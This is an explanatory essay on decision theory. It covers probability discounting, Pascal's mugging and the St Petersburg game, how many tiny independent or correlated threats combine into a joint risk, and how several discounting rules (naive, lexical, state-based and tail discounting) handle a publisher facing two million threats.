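# Many small-probability threats against agents that ignore tiny probabilities

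## Why would an agent ignore tiny probabilities when it is threatened?

Probability discounting is a rule in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should act when it doesn't know what its acts will bring about. An agent that follows the rule treats every probability below a chosen threshold as zero when it decides what to do. Philosophers have defended the rule mainly as protection against far-fetched promises and threats, whose stakes can be so large that they would override everything else in an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits. The agent can easily dismiss one absurd threat from one stranger, but the rule seems to protect it less well against many threats, or against a serious risk that somebody has split into pieces that each fall below the threshold.

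### Expected utility and threats

On the standard theory, a rational agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In symbols, following Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, the expected utility of an option X is

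EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, p(o) is the probability of o if the agent chooses X, and u(o) is its utility. The online essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* contains a small example. A fair coin pays an agent $6 on heads and costs it $4 on tails. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, the bet is worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1. Declining is worth 0, so the agent bets.

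Two arguments support expected utility theory. First, over many gambles the average gain is very likely to be close to the expected gain, so maximising expected gain is very likely to be the best policy in the long run. Second, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet four consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Kosonen points out that the long-run argument fails in the cases that cause trouble here. If a prize is so improbable that it will almost certainly never turn up, even over millions of tries, chasing it will almost certainly do worse than ignoring it.

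A threat is a declared intention to cause harm unless a demand is met, made in order to get the demand met. Suppose an agent would lose c by complying and H if the threat were carried out, and that the threatener will carry it out with probability p if the agent refuses and never if it complies. An expected-utility maximiser then complies whenever p × H is greater than c. If c is 10 and H is 1,000, it complies when p is 1 in 50 (an expected loss of 20) and refuses when p is 1 in 200 (an expected loss of 5). A threatener can therefore push the agent towards complying by becoming more credible or by threatening something worse. In everyday life, threatening something worse soon stops working, because people have a fair idea of how much harm a mugger can do to them.

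### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, that limit is missing, and a stranger backs a small demand with an enormous promise or threat that is very unlikely to be carried out. The name plays on Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it reasonable to believe in God, but the mugging doesn't require infinite stakes.

In the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, each extra arrow means repeating the operation before it. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three, the number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, more than seven trillion layers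 high, and the mugger's number, with four, is far larger.

Yudkowsky worried that such a large number can be written so briefly. Solomonoff induction, a formal way to assign probabilities to hypotheses before seeing any evidence, gives lower probabilities to hypotheses that need longer computer programs to describe them. Each additional arrow adds very little to the length of the program, so it lowers the probability by a modest factor while increasing the number of victims enormously. A person would dismiss the mugger, but an AI that reasoned this way would calculate the expected harm. Yudkowsky raised the case as a problem for such an AI and had no solution.

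One of the first readers to comment on the post objected that the possibilities should cancel, since refusing might save the victims just as easily as doom them. Another answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict. The stakes are so large that even a slightly higher probability of dooming the victims than of saving them settles the choice in the mugger's favour.

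*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) recasts the case as a promise, in a short dialogue with more manageable numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal instead. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, worth one happy day to him, and he places no upper limit on the value of happy days of life. He puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in exchange for the wallet. The promise is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days in expectation, 99 more than the wallet, so Pascal hands the wallet over.

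The natural defence is to believe the mugger less as the offer grows. Bostrom's Pascal tries this: he allows a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing 100 livres but a much lower chance of seeing 20,000, because he doubts that the man has so much money. For the defence to work in general, the probability that the mugger delivers N happy days must fall at least as fast as N rises, for every N. The mugger gets round this by asking how likely it is that he will deliver whatever he promises, however large. If Pascal's answer is any fixed number q above zero, the mugger only has to name an N greater than the value of the wallet divided by q. An agent with unbounded utility, which sets no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, will then always hand over the wallet if the promise is large enough.

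Several philosophers disagree with Pascal's answer to the mugger. Peter Baumann argued that the probability of the mugger delivering the payoff should fall faster than the payoff rises. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why it might. If a vast number of people exist, very few of them can control the fate of all the others, so an agent should think it correspondingly unlikely that it is one of those few. Kosonen replies that this reasoning is weaker when the mugger promises to lengthen the victim's own life, since great influence over one's own future is less surprising than great influence over a multitude of strangers. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that a penalty in proportion to the number of people affected would make it absurdly improbable that anyone alive now could do something about global warming, which will affect billions of people not yet born. These proposals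 may still contain part of the answer, but they work only if the agent's probabilities fall fast enough for payoffs of every size, because the mugger can exploit a single exception.

Some people accept the conclusion and pay. Philosophers call their view fanaticism, and Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, describes how counterintuitive it is. Offered a choice between a long and happy life for certain and a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of an even better life and otherwise instant death, most people would take the sure thing however good the better life was. But there is a serious argument for fanaticism. Kosonen retells it as a story, due to Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in which the devil visits a person with one year to live. He offers ten years instead, with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every trade multiplies the years offered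 by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by a tenth of a percent, so every trade looks good. After 50,000 trades, the person has about 2 chances in 10²² of a nearly endless life and dies soon afterwards. Anyone who wants to avoid that ending has to refuse a trade at some point or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

### Counting small probabilities as nothing

Discounters ignore tiny probabilities, an idea that is much older than the mugging and comes from a puzzle about gambling. In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game, now known as the St Petersburg game, to his colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort. In Gabriel Cramer's later, simpler version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays the player 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The expected payment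 is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 and so on. Every term equals ½ and the terms never end, so the sum is infinite, but no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play.

Nicolaus Bernoulli first stated the remedy in a letter of February 1714, which Richard Pulskamp translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Cases of very small probability, he wrote, "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they would add to the expectation. Cramer, and later Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli, argued instead that additional money matters less and less to a person who already has a lot. Nicolaus thought people decline the game because they are practically certain to lose by it, not because they consider how useful an enormous fortune would be. His objection goes beyond psychology, because Cramer and Daniel's explanation fails when the prize is something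 that does not lose value as it accumulates. Kosonen suggests that days of life may be an example.

Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argued that rationality does not require an agent to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. On this view, an agent may ignore tiny probabilities but need not. Smith was addressing the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game to which standard theory cannot assign a definite value. Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that an agent should ignore tiny probabilities, and called the practice Nicolausian discounting after its inventor.

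Proposals for how small a probability must be before it can be ignored vary widely. Nicolaus's uncle Jacob Bernoulli wanted magistrates to set a standard of "moral certainty", the degree of assurance that a court could treat as complete, and mentioned 99/100 and 999/1000 as candidates. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer, 2010) traces the discounting threshold back to this idea. The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) explains that he took this figure from his mortality tables, where it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a chance that men of that age do not fear. The Marquis de Condorcet reasoned similarly and arrived at 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within 24 hours and a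 37-year-old's, which nobody worries about. Monton's figure is far lower, about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and he regards the threshold as subjective within reason, so it can differ between people.

Monton's threshold is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's, and the theory provides no way to determine the right value, which may not even lie between them. Experiments do not settle it either. Neugebauer asked people what they would pay for versions of the St Petersburg game with different maximum prizes. They offered the same amount for every version that allowed more than six tails in a row, and he concluded that they neglected outcomes with a probability of 1 in 64 or less. That threshold is far higher than any philosopher recommends, and how people price a small gamble may be a poor guide to how anyone should treat a threat of death.

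An agent with a high threshold ignores dangers that sensible people insure against, while a low threshold keeps some of the fanaticism it was supposed to remove. Kosonen notes that an agent with unbounded utility and a threshold just under 1 in 2 quadrillion would still give up any sure benefit for a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance of some greater one. Making the threshold vague reduces the oddity but doesn't remove it. Nicolaus Bernoulli saw the difficulty by 1728, when he wrote to Cramer that the limits of these small probabilities are not precise, and that there is no good reason to dismiss a chance of 1 in 100 while taking a chance of 1 in 99 into account.

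### How the rule refuses a mugger

The simplest version of the rule is naive discounting. The agent ignores each outcome whose own probability is below the threshold, and then maximises expected utility over the rest. Kosonen describes the first step as conditionalising: the agent reasons as if it knew that the very improbable outcomes will not occur, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to one. If t is the threshold, the value of an option X becomes

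EUₜ(X) = [ Σ p(o) · u(o) ] ÷ [ Σ p(o) ]

where both sums run only over the outcomes with p(o) ≥ t. The formula presupposes a settled list of outcomes, at least one of which reaches the threshold.

If Pascal hands his wallet to Bostrom's mugger, he loses it for nothing with probability 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ and gains the 1,000 quadrillion days the mugger offers with probability 10⁻¹⁶. If Pascal uses Monton's threshold, he ignores the second outcome because its probability is a fifth of the threshold. Handing over the wallet is then worth −1 and keeping it is worth 0, so he keeps it.

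A threat also fails against this agent. If the agent refuses, the harm H follows with a probability p that is below t, so the agent leaves it out of the sum. Refusing is then worth 0 and paying is worth −c, so the agent refuses. The mugger gains nothing by threatening more victims and can only succeed by being more credible. In Bostrom's example, Pascal would have handed over his wallet if he had thought the mugger five times as likely to deliver, because the probability would then have reached Monton's threshold.

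The other common remedy is a bounded utility function, which has a highest and a lowest possible value. If no outcome can be worse than −B, a threat with probability p has an expected loss of at most p × B, so a sufficiently improbable threat fails no matter how many victims the mugger names.

### One threat and many

In both calculations the agent faced one mugger and compared one probability with the threshold. Bernoulli's letter of 1728 instead adds probabilities together. He supposed that a man who will not pay 20 coins for the game regards any prize of 32 coins or more as impossible. There are infinitely many such prizes, with probabilities of 1/64, 1/128, 1/256 and so on, which sum to 1/32. Bernoulli took this sum as the probability that the man ignores. Small chances also add up for Buffon's man of 56, who may disregard his chance of dying today, and do the same every morning, but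 would be unwise to disregard his chance of dying within ten years.

An agent that discounts threats one at a time is in a similar position if a thousand muggers approach it, each making a threat whose probability is just below the agent's threshold, t. Can many such threats together defeat an agent that would rightly refuse any one of them? If so, must the agent compare t with the probability that at least one of the harms occurs?

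## When do many negligible threats add up to a serious risk?

An agent that ignores each of a million threats separately because its probability is tiny acts as if all of them together posed no risk. That would be correct if each probability really were zero. In *Correspondence*, a letter to a philosophy journal, Parfit (1981) allowed that a benefit too small for anyone to notice might plausibly count as no benefit, but denied that a very small chance could plausibly count as no chance. How wrong the agent is depends on the joint probability of harm, which is the probability that at least one of the threatened harms occurs.

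### Independent threats

Suppose that n people each threaten an agent, and that each will cause harm with probability p if the agent refuses. Suppose also that the threats are independent, so that learning how some of them turned out would give the agent no information about the rest. One threat comes to nothing with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all n threats come to nothing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case at least one harm occurs, so the joint probability of harm is

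1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the threshold t is 1 in a million, roughly a cyclist's risk of dying over 35 miles. The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes this comparison from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Another essay, *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, proposes the same figure as a cautious limit, because people routinely insure against risks of about that size, or work to reduce them, and are not thought gullible for it. Suppose also that each threat has a probability p of 1 in two million, half the threshold. A naive discounter then ignores every one of them.

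Two such threats have a joint probability of 2p − p², which is about 1 in 4 trillion below 1 in a million. Even an agent that compared t with the joint probability would therefore ignore both threats. A third threat raises the joint probability to about 1.5 in a million, so the agent would have to take the three seriously.

Kosonen relies on the same kind of step in an argument about population ethics. Many couples each choose a gamble with a tiny, independent chance of giving their child a very good life. After some number k of these choices, the chance that at least one child gets such a life is still negligible, but after k + 1 it no longer is. (In the example of the threats, k is 2.) It may seem implausible that one more choice could matter so much, and Kosonen suggests in reply that the threshold may be vague. If it is, there may be no exact number at which a group of threats begins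 to count, but very large groups still count. About 1.39 million independent threats give an even chance of at least one harm, and two million give about 63%, so an agent that dismissed all two million one by one would probably suffer at least one of the harms.

Adding the threats' probabilities gives an upper limit on their joint probability. The chance that at least one of two harms occurs is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both occur, so it cannot exceed the sum. Each further threat likewise adds no more than its own p, so the joint probability of n threats never exceeds np, whether or not the threats are independent. For a few tiny independent risks, the limit is almost exact. Kaufman calculates in *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* that for someone who twice takes a 1-in-a-million risk of death, doubling the risk is off by only 0.00005%. Adding is less accurate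 for likelier events (it would make tails certain in two tosses of a coin) and for very large numbers of unlikely ones. For the two million threats, np is 1, but the true probability is 63%.

The limit is useful because an agent often has little idea how its risks are related. In a discussion of risk regulation, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, imagine drinking water that contains hundreds of chemicals, none with a cancer risk above 1 in 10 million a year. If there are 300 of them, their combined yearly risk is at most 3 in 100,000. This is thirty times t, so the limit does not justify ignoring the chemicals. But the combined risk could be much lower, and might be no greater than the risk from the worst chemical alone. Similarly, the joint probability of two million threats could lie anywhere between 1 in two million and certainty, depending on how the threats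 are related.

### Threats that rest on one hypothesis

Suppose that a crowd of muggers all claim to have magic powers, and that none of them could do the harm they threaten unless magic exists. If the probability that magic exists is q, the probability that at least one of them does so cannot exceed q, however many muggers there are.

If magic does exist, a particular mugger may still be bluffing. Let r be the probability that a given mugger would do the harm if magic exists, and suppose that in that case the muggers act independently of one another. A single threat then has probability p = qr, and the joint probability of harm is

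q(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

The part in brackets is the earlier formula with r in place of p. It approaches 1 as the crowd grows, so the joint probability rises towards q but never exceeds it. Engineers use a similar model for machines whose parts can fail together. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* (Atwood 1980), written for the American nuclear regulator, analyses a version in which a random shock hits a system and each component then has the same probability of failing.

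The table compares three crowds of muggers in which each threat has a probability of 1 in 2 million. In the second crowd, the threats depend on a hypothesis with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so r is 1 in 2,000. In the third, they depend on a hypothesis with a probability of 1 in 1.5 million, so r is 3 in 4.

| Number of threats | Independent | Shared hypothesis, q = 1 in 1,000 | Shared hypothesis, q = 1 in 1.5 million |
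|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |
| 2 | just under 1 in a million | just under 1 in a million | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 3 | 1.5 in a million | 1.5 in a million | 1 in 1.52 million |
| 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 2 million | 63% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |

The third crowd never reaches the threshold of 1 in a million. The second reaches it with three threats, as the independent crowd does, but harm never becomes likely however many threats are added. A shared hypothesis keeps the joint probability below the threshold t for crowds of every size only if the hypothesis is no more probable than t.

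These differences need not matter to an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose each of two million people threatens to kill one person, and each threat has a 1-in-two-million chance of being carried out. If the threats are independent, there is a 63% chance that somebody dies. If they can only be carried out together, there is a 1-in-two-million chance that two million people die. The expected number of deaths is 1 in both cases, so a maximiser that counts every death equally regards them as equally bad. An agent that compares t with the joint probability takes the independent threats seriously but ignores the possible massacre. Kosonen quotes a later passage in which Parfit holds that tiny chances matter when the stakes are very high, and also when people will take the chance very many times. A discounter has to reject the point about high stakes, because the mugger uses the same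 argument. It can accept the point about repetition, but only where the chances are independent enough to accumulate.

Kosonen illustrates the role of independence with one mugger and a googolplex of agents (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Each agent gets the offer that Bostrom's Pascal got, and they all pay. The probability that at least one of them receives the thousand quadrillion happy days is still small, because every agent's outcome depends on whether the same mugger has magic powers. If the agents' chances were independent, that probability could be high enough to make discounting a mistake, at least on the view that agents should consider the risks they face collectively as well as their own.

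The example works because magic powers are so improbable, not just because there is a single mugger. Suppose the same agents faced a man who claimed to have poisoned some of their wells, and there was a 1-in-1,000 chance that he had any poison. Each agent might reasonably estimate the probability that its own well was poisoned at below 1 in a million, yet the probability that at least one well was poisoned could be close to 1 in 1,000.

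### Telling separate threats from repeated ones

An agent rarely knows q and r in advance, but it can estimate them by imagining that somebody has just carried out one of the threats and asking how likely the next one would then be. In the model of the shared hypothesis, that probability is r, because a single act of magic proves that magic exists, and q is p divided by r. With the numbers used here, if the agent would give the next threat a probability of 1 in 2 or more, then q is at most 1 in a million and no number of these threats can reach the threshold. If it would still give the next threat only 1 in two million, then q is 1 and the threats are independent. Most people who had watched one mugger work real magic would take the next one very seriously, but they would hardly revise their opinion of a stranger with a knife after hearing that an unrelated stranger had set fire to a house.

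One way to judge whether threats are separate is to ask what each would need in order to succeed. Zio (2025), in lecture slides on dependent failures, lists ways in which the systems of an industrial plant can fail together: a fire or flood may strike all of them, or they may draw power from the same supply. One defence is diversity, which means using equipment that comes from different manufacturers or works on different physical principles. Diversity among threats is also evidence that they are separate. A knife, a forged document and a contaminated well have little in common, but a thousand different curses would all fail if curses don't work.

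The agent's evidence can also link threats. If it has heard of a hundred plots from one informant, they all become less credible once the informant turns out to be a liar. Similarly, a mugger's claim to have a million colleagues rests on one person's word. Motives can link threats as well. A hundred letters from one author all depend on that person's willingness to do harm, and a gang's threats may all depend on the same order from its leader, whereas a hundred people with unrelated grudges could each act alone.

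Dependence between failures usually makes an engineered system less safe. An aircraft with two engines is in the greatest danger when both fail, so anything that could stop both at once adds to the risk. An agent that faces many threats suffers if even one of them comes true, and for a given p a shared requirement makes that less likely. Dependence can also mean that one event makes another less likely. Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, gives the example of two machines that heat or shake each other, so that when one stops the other is less likely to fail. Similarly, if two rival gangs threaten to burn down the same shop, only one of them can do it. If each threat has a probability of 1 in two million, the probability that one of them comes true is exactly 1 in a million. Under the rule as Barrington (2022) states it in *Deontological decision theory*, only probabilities strictly below t count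 as zero. If t is 1 in a million, the agent must therefore attend to the gangs, though it could ignore two independent threats of the same size.

The ceiling q holds only if the harm can't happen any other way. Atwood's model allows components to fail without any shock, and a mugger without magic could still hurt the agent by ordinary means, such as with a gun. If each mugger in the table's third crowd has an additional, independent chance of 1 in a billion of doing so, the joint probability of harm reaches the threshold with 334 muggers. Beyond that number, almost all the extra risk from a larger crowd is of ordinary violence, which the agent can weigh without giving the magic any more credence than before.

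### Which crowds threaten the threshold

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold causes serious problems when ordinary dangers have separate causes. A judge who receives 20,000 threatening letters from unrelated people over a career, each with a 1-in-2-million chance of leading to an attack, has about a 1% chance of being attacked. This is 10,000 times a threshold of 1 in a million, though each letter alone falls below it. Unintended dangers add up in the same way. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries a risk of injury of about 8 in a million. An agent with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would ignore that risk every time, but at one crossing a day for fifty years it would have about a 14% chance of injury. These figures assume independence, which is often wrong for larger disasters. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in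 an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) argues that a well-known theorem about catastrophic risk has limited relevance to real catastrophes because it treats the risks to individuals as independent.

Muggers who all appeal to the same magic pose a much weaker objection, because if the magic is less probable than t, no number of them can raise the joint probability above t. Even independent threats can be too improbable to add up to a serious risk in any realistic number. Bostrom's Pascal gives his mugger 1 chance in 10 quadrillion. Reaching 1 in a million would take about ten billion independent muggers of that kind, which is more than the number of people alive. Kosonen describes a more extreme case in which Satan offers humanity a gamble on a biased coin every fifty years. Across 20 million offers, the probability of winning even once is 1 in a googolplex.

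Threats are harder to deal with when the agent doesn't understand how they are connected. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* distinguished probabilities that rest on well-understood mechanisms, as with votes or asteroids, from those that people more or less make up, which could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. An agent that makes up its probabilities has little basis for judging whether threats are independent, and its joint probability has to reflect that doubt. Suppose it is 99% sure that two million threats will either all cause harm or all cause none, and thinks there is a 1% chance that they are independent. The joint probability of harm is then about 0.6%, thousands of times the threshold. The agent can ignore so many threats only if it is almost certain that they share a far-fetched requirement. It can be that confident about muggers who threaten cosmic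 destruction by magic, but seldom about two million strangers with ordinary weapons.

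## What exactly is compared with the threshold?

Suppose a publisher is deciding whether to release a controversial book. Two million people have each threatened to damage her property if she does. She can satisfy all of them by withdrawing the book, which would cost her $20,000. As before, the threats are independent, each has a 1-in-2-million chance of coming true, and the threshold t is 1 in a million. If she publishes, there is a 63% chance of at least one attack. Each attack would cost her $100,000, so her expected loss from publishing is $100,000. An agent that maximised expected utility, counting each dollar as one unit, would withdraw the book.

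The publisher makes only one choice, so she faces all the threats at once. Several forms of probability discounting still recommend publishing, because they never compare the 63% with the threshold.

### Improbable outcomes

A naive discounter ignores each outcome whose own probability is below t. If the publisher describes the outcomes in detail, one is that only the first letter-writer attacks, another is that only the second does, and so on. Each has a probability of about 1 in 5.4 million, which is the 1-in-2-million chance that that letter-writer attacks multiplied by the 37% chance that nobody else does. Any particular combination of several attacks is even less likely. Only the outcome with no attacks reaches the threshold, so the publisher treats it as certain and goes ahead.

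She would have withdrawn the book if she had distinguished only two outcomes, "attack" and "no attack". The individuation problem is that whether a possibility falls below the threshold depends on how finely the agent describes the possibilities. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) gives the example of a sure offer of one more year of happy life. An agent could regard it as a single outcome with a probability of 1, or as a trillion slightly different outcomes that all fall below a threshold of 1 in a billion. Some gambles are finely divided from the start. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a lottery that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some enormous number. The lottery is clearly worth playing, but every possible payment is too improbable to count.

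The obvious remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other, which means grouping them by utility. Kosonen considers this the least arbitrary way to distinguish outcomes. It works for the publisher as long as every attack would cost her exactly $100,000. All the outcomes with one attack then count as a single outcome, with a probability of 37%. Two attacks have a probability of 18%, three have 6%, and every number up to nine has a probability above 1 in a million. She therefore takes the possible attacks into account and withdraws the book.

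But the letter-writers can undo this by making their threats slightly unequal. Suppose the first threatens $100,000.00 of damage, the second $100,000.01, the third $100,000.02, and so on up to nearly $120,000. The publisher would rather lose a cent less, so no two of these attacks are equally bad, and each is again a separate outcome with a probability of 1 in 5.4 million. (Different pairs of attacks can add up to the same total, but the probability of any one total is still far below the threshold.) She ignores them all and publishes, with the same 63% chance of losing at least $100,000. People who want the book withdrawn would do better to make their threats exactly equal. Her decision depends on differences of a cent between one threat and the next, which make no real difference to the danger.

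*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests merging neighbouring outcomes until each group has a probability above the threshold. In the publisher's case, groups of six would be enough. But if any outcomes can be merged, the agent never ignores anything, because it can merge even a mugger's threat to kill trillions of people with something more likely. The suggestion therefore needs a limit on how different the outcomes in a group can be, and it is hard to see how to set one that isn't arbitrary.

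### Ignored chances as tiebreakers

Naive discounting has another fault, even if everyone agrees on the list of outcomes. Kosonen compares having no ticket with having one that pays $1,000,000 with some probability below the threshold and nothing otherwise. A naive discounter ignores the prize and is indifferent between the two, though the ticket cannot do harm and might make its owner rich. Similarly, an agent that ignores a threat would see no reason to accept a free lock that would prevent the attack.

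These verdicts violate statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some possible state. A state is a way the world might turn out that, together with the agent's choice, determines the outcome. Monton replied that expected utility theory violates the principle too. An ideally thin dart has zero probability of hitting any given point on a board, so a prize for hitting that point adds nothing to expected utility. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the discounter ignores outcomes that have a probability above zero and sometimes occur.

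Lexical discounting is a simple repair. The agent first ranks its options as a naive discounter would, then breaks any ties by ordinary expected utility, with the tiny probabilities included. It now takes the ticket and the lock. But for the publisher, the first step values publishing at 0 and withdrawing the book at −20,000, so she has no tie to break and still publishes.

The repair also fails to prevent other violations of dominance. In one of Kosonen's examples, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the agent chooses between two gambles. The threshold here is 3%, which keeps the numbers simple.

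| Number drawn | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Gamble B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Gamble B is better, since it pays $90 more if the number is 50 and the same otherwise. The chance of winning $100 is 1% in A and 2% in B, so the agent ignores that prize in both. In A, this leaves 99 numbers, of which 50 pay $10, and the gamble is worth $5.05. In B, the agent also ignores number 50, because it now pays $100. This leaves 98 numbers, of which 49 pay $10, and the gamble is worth $5. The agent therefore prefers A.

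### Improbable states

In this example the agent ignored number 50 when it evaluated B but not when it evaluated A. State discounting is meant to prevent this by ignoring improbable states instead of improbable outcomes. If the agent ignores 50 and 51 for both gambles, each is worth $5, and ordinary expected utility breaks the tie in favour of B.

States can also be described too finely, and Kosonen again groups them by utility. Two numbers belong to the same state if each option under comparison is equally good with either number. The grouping depends on which options the agent compares, and Kosonen distinguishes three versions.

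Baseline state discounting compares each option separately with the status quo, which here means winning nothing. In A, number 50 pays the same as 1 to 49, so the agent groups it with them. In B, it pays the same as 51, and the two together have a probability of only 2%. The agent therefore ignores 50 in B but not in A, and prefers A, as the lexical discounter did.

Pairwise state discounting compares the options two at a time. It gets A and B right but can lead to cyclic preferences. Kosonen shows this with three other gambles and a threshold of 2%.

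| Number drawn | 1 | 2 | 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Gamble Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Gamble Z | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the agent compares X with Y, numbers 1 and 2 form one state with a probability of 2%, which is just enough to count. X is worth $20 and Y is worth $10, so X wins. When it compares Y with Z, number 1 is a state by itself, so the agent ignores it, and Y wins by $10 to $1. When it compares Z with X, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states because Z pays differently on them. The agent ignores both, and Z wins by $1 to $0. The agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so whichever gamble it picks, it would rather have another.

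Set-dependent state discounting avoids this by comparing all the available options at once. With X, Y and Z available, the agent ignores numbers 1 and 2 and chooses Y. But if somebody withdraws Z, which the agent would never have taken, the two numbers merge into one state again and the agent switches to X. This would be dangerous for an agent under threat, because anyone who can add a useless option can split a serious risk into states that are each too improbable for the agent to consider.

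The pairwise and set-dependent versions also violate stochastic dominance, which says that one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility and a higher chance of reaching some level. In Kosonen's example, two separate coins that can land on their edges decide gambles A and B, with the same chances of each prize as in the first table. B gives the same chance as A of at least $10 and twice the chance of $100. But each state in which either coin lands on its edge now has a probability below the threshold, and in the remaining states A pays slightly more often, so the agent prefers A.

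None of the three versions helps the publisher when her threats are unequal. Each attack has a different price, so each belongs to a different state, and she ignores them all.

### The ends of the distribution

Under tail discounting, the agent arranges everything that might happen from worst to best and removes a probability of t from each end, rather than testing possibilities one by one. It then calculates the expected utility of what remains, dividing by 1 − 2t so that the remaining probabilities add up to one. If two options tie, it compares their ordinary expected utilities.

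The cut can remove only part of an outcome's probability. In gamble A of the first table, the best 3% consists of the 1% chance of $100 and 2% from the chance of $10. This leaves a 48% chance of $10 out of the remaining 94%, which is worth about $5.11. In gamble B, the best 3% consists of the 2% chance of $100 and 1% from the chance of $10, and the remainder is also worth about $5.11. The tiebreaker then correctly favours B.

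If the publisher uses tail discounting, she ignores only the worst millionth of the possibilities, in which about nine or more attacks happen together. With the unequal threats, this reduces her expected loss of about $110,000 by roughly a dollar, so she withdraws the book. She would do the same however finely she described the attacks, because slightly different harms stay next to each other in the ranking and tail discounting removes the same total probability from them.

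Tail discounting therefore pools the risks within a single choice automatically. Suppose that refusing a demand leads to a harm H with joint probability P, and otherwise costs nothing. If P is no greater than t, the harm lies entirely within the ignored part and refusing is worth 0. If P is greater than t but less than 1 − t, the value of refusing is

−H × (P − t) ÷ (1 − 2t)

The agent counts only the amount by which P exceeds t. For three of the threats, P is 1.5 in a million, so the agent counts 0.5 in a million, a third of the real risk. For two million threats, P is 63%, and the agent counts almost all of it.

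Beckstead and Thomas describe a simpler version, in which each outcome is either wholly ignored or wholly counted. An outcome is extreme if the probability of getting it or something worse, or of getting it or something better, is at most t. The agent compares its options by their other outcomes and uses the extreme ones only to break ties. A harm with a joint probability just above t therefore counts in full. But if the harms are slightly unequal, the agent ignores the worst of them as long as their combined probability is at most t, so near the threshold a difference of a few cents can still change the result. Taken literally, this version also prefers gamble A to gamble B, for the same reason lexical discounting does. A more formal version in Beckstead and Thomas's notes avoids both problems by allowing an outcome to be partly ignored, as Kosonen's does.

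Pruss instead has the agent find the utility at which each tail begins and replace everything more extreme with that utility, so a catastrophe in the tail counts as a lesser disaster instead of disappearing. The publisher would then treat a very large number of attacks as if it were about nine. (Pruss gives each tail half of the threshold, but the comparison is easier if each tail gets t.) The method has no tiebreaker, so it would leave the agent indifferent between A and B. Kosonen's stochastic discounting is similar, but it has a tiebreaker and measures gains and losses separately, relative to a neutral point.

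The table shows how much of the joint probability of harm each rule counts.

| Rule | Three equal threats | Three slightly unequal threats | Two million slightly unequal threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting, with outcomes sorted by utility | 1.5 in a million | None | None |
| Tail discounting as Kosonen states it | 0.5 in a million | 0.5 in a million | 63% |
| Beckstead and Thomas's simpler version | 1.5 in a million | 0.5 in a million | 63% |
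| Pruss's trimming, with t at each end | 1.5 in a million | 1.5 in a million | 63% |

The last three rules differ only near the threshold, and any of them would protect the publisher when the crowd is large. But they share a weakness, however the agent describes its risks. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, under tail discounting, the worst harm with a probability just below the threshold matters less than the mildest harm with a probability just above it. The agent would rather risk the suffering of 10⁸⁰ people for a year than the suffering of one person for an hour, if the second risk was slightly more probable and the threshold lay between them.

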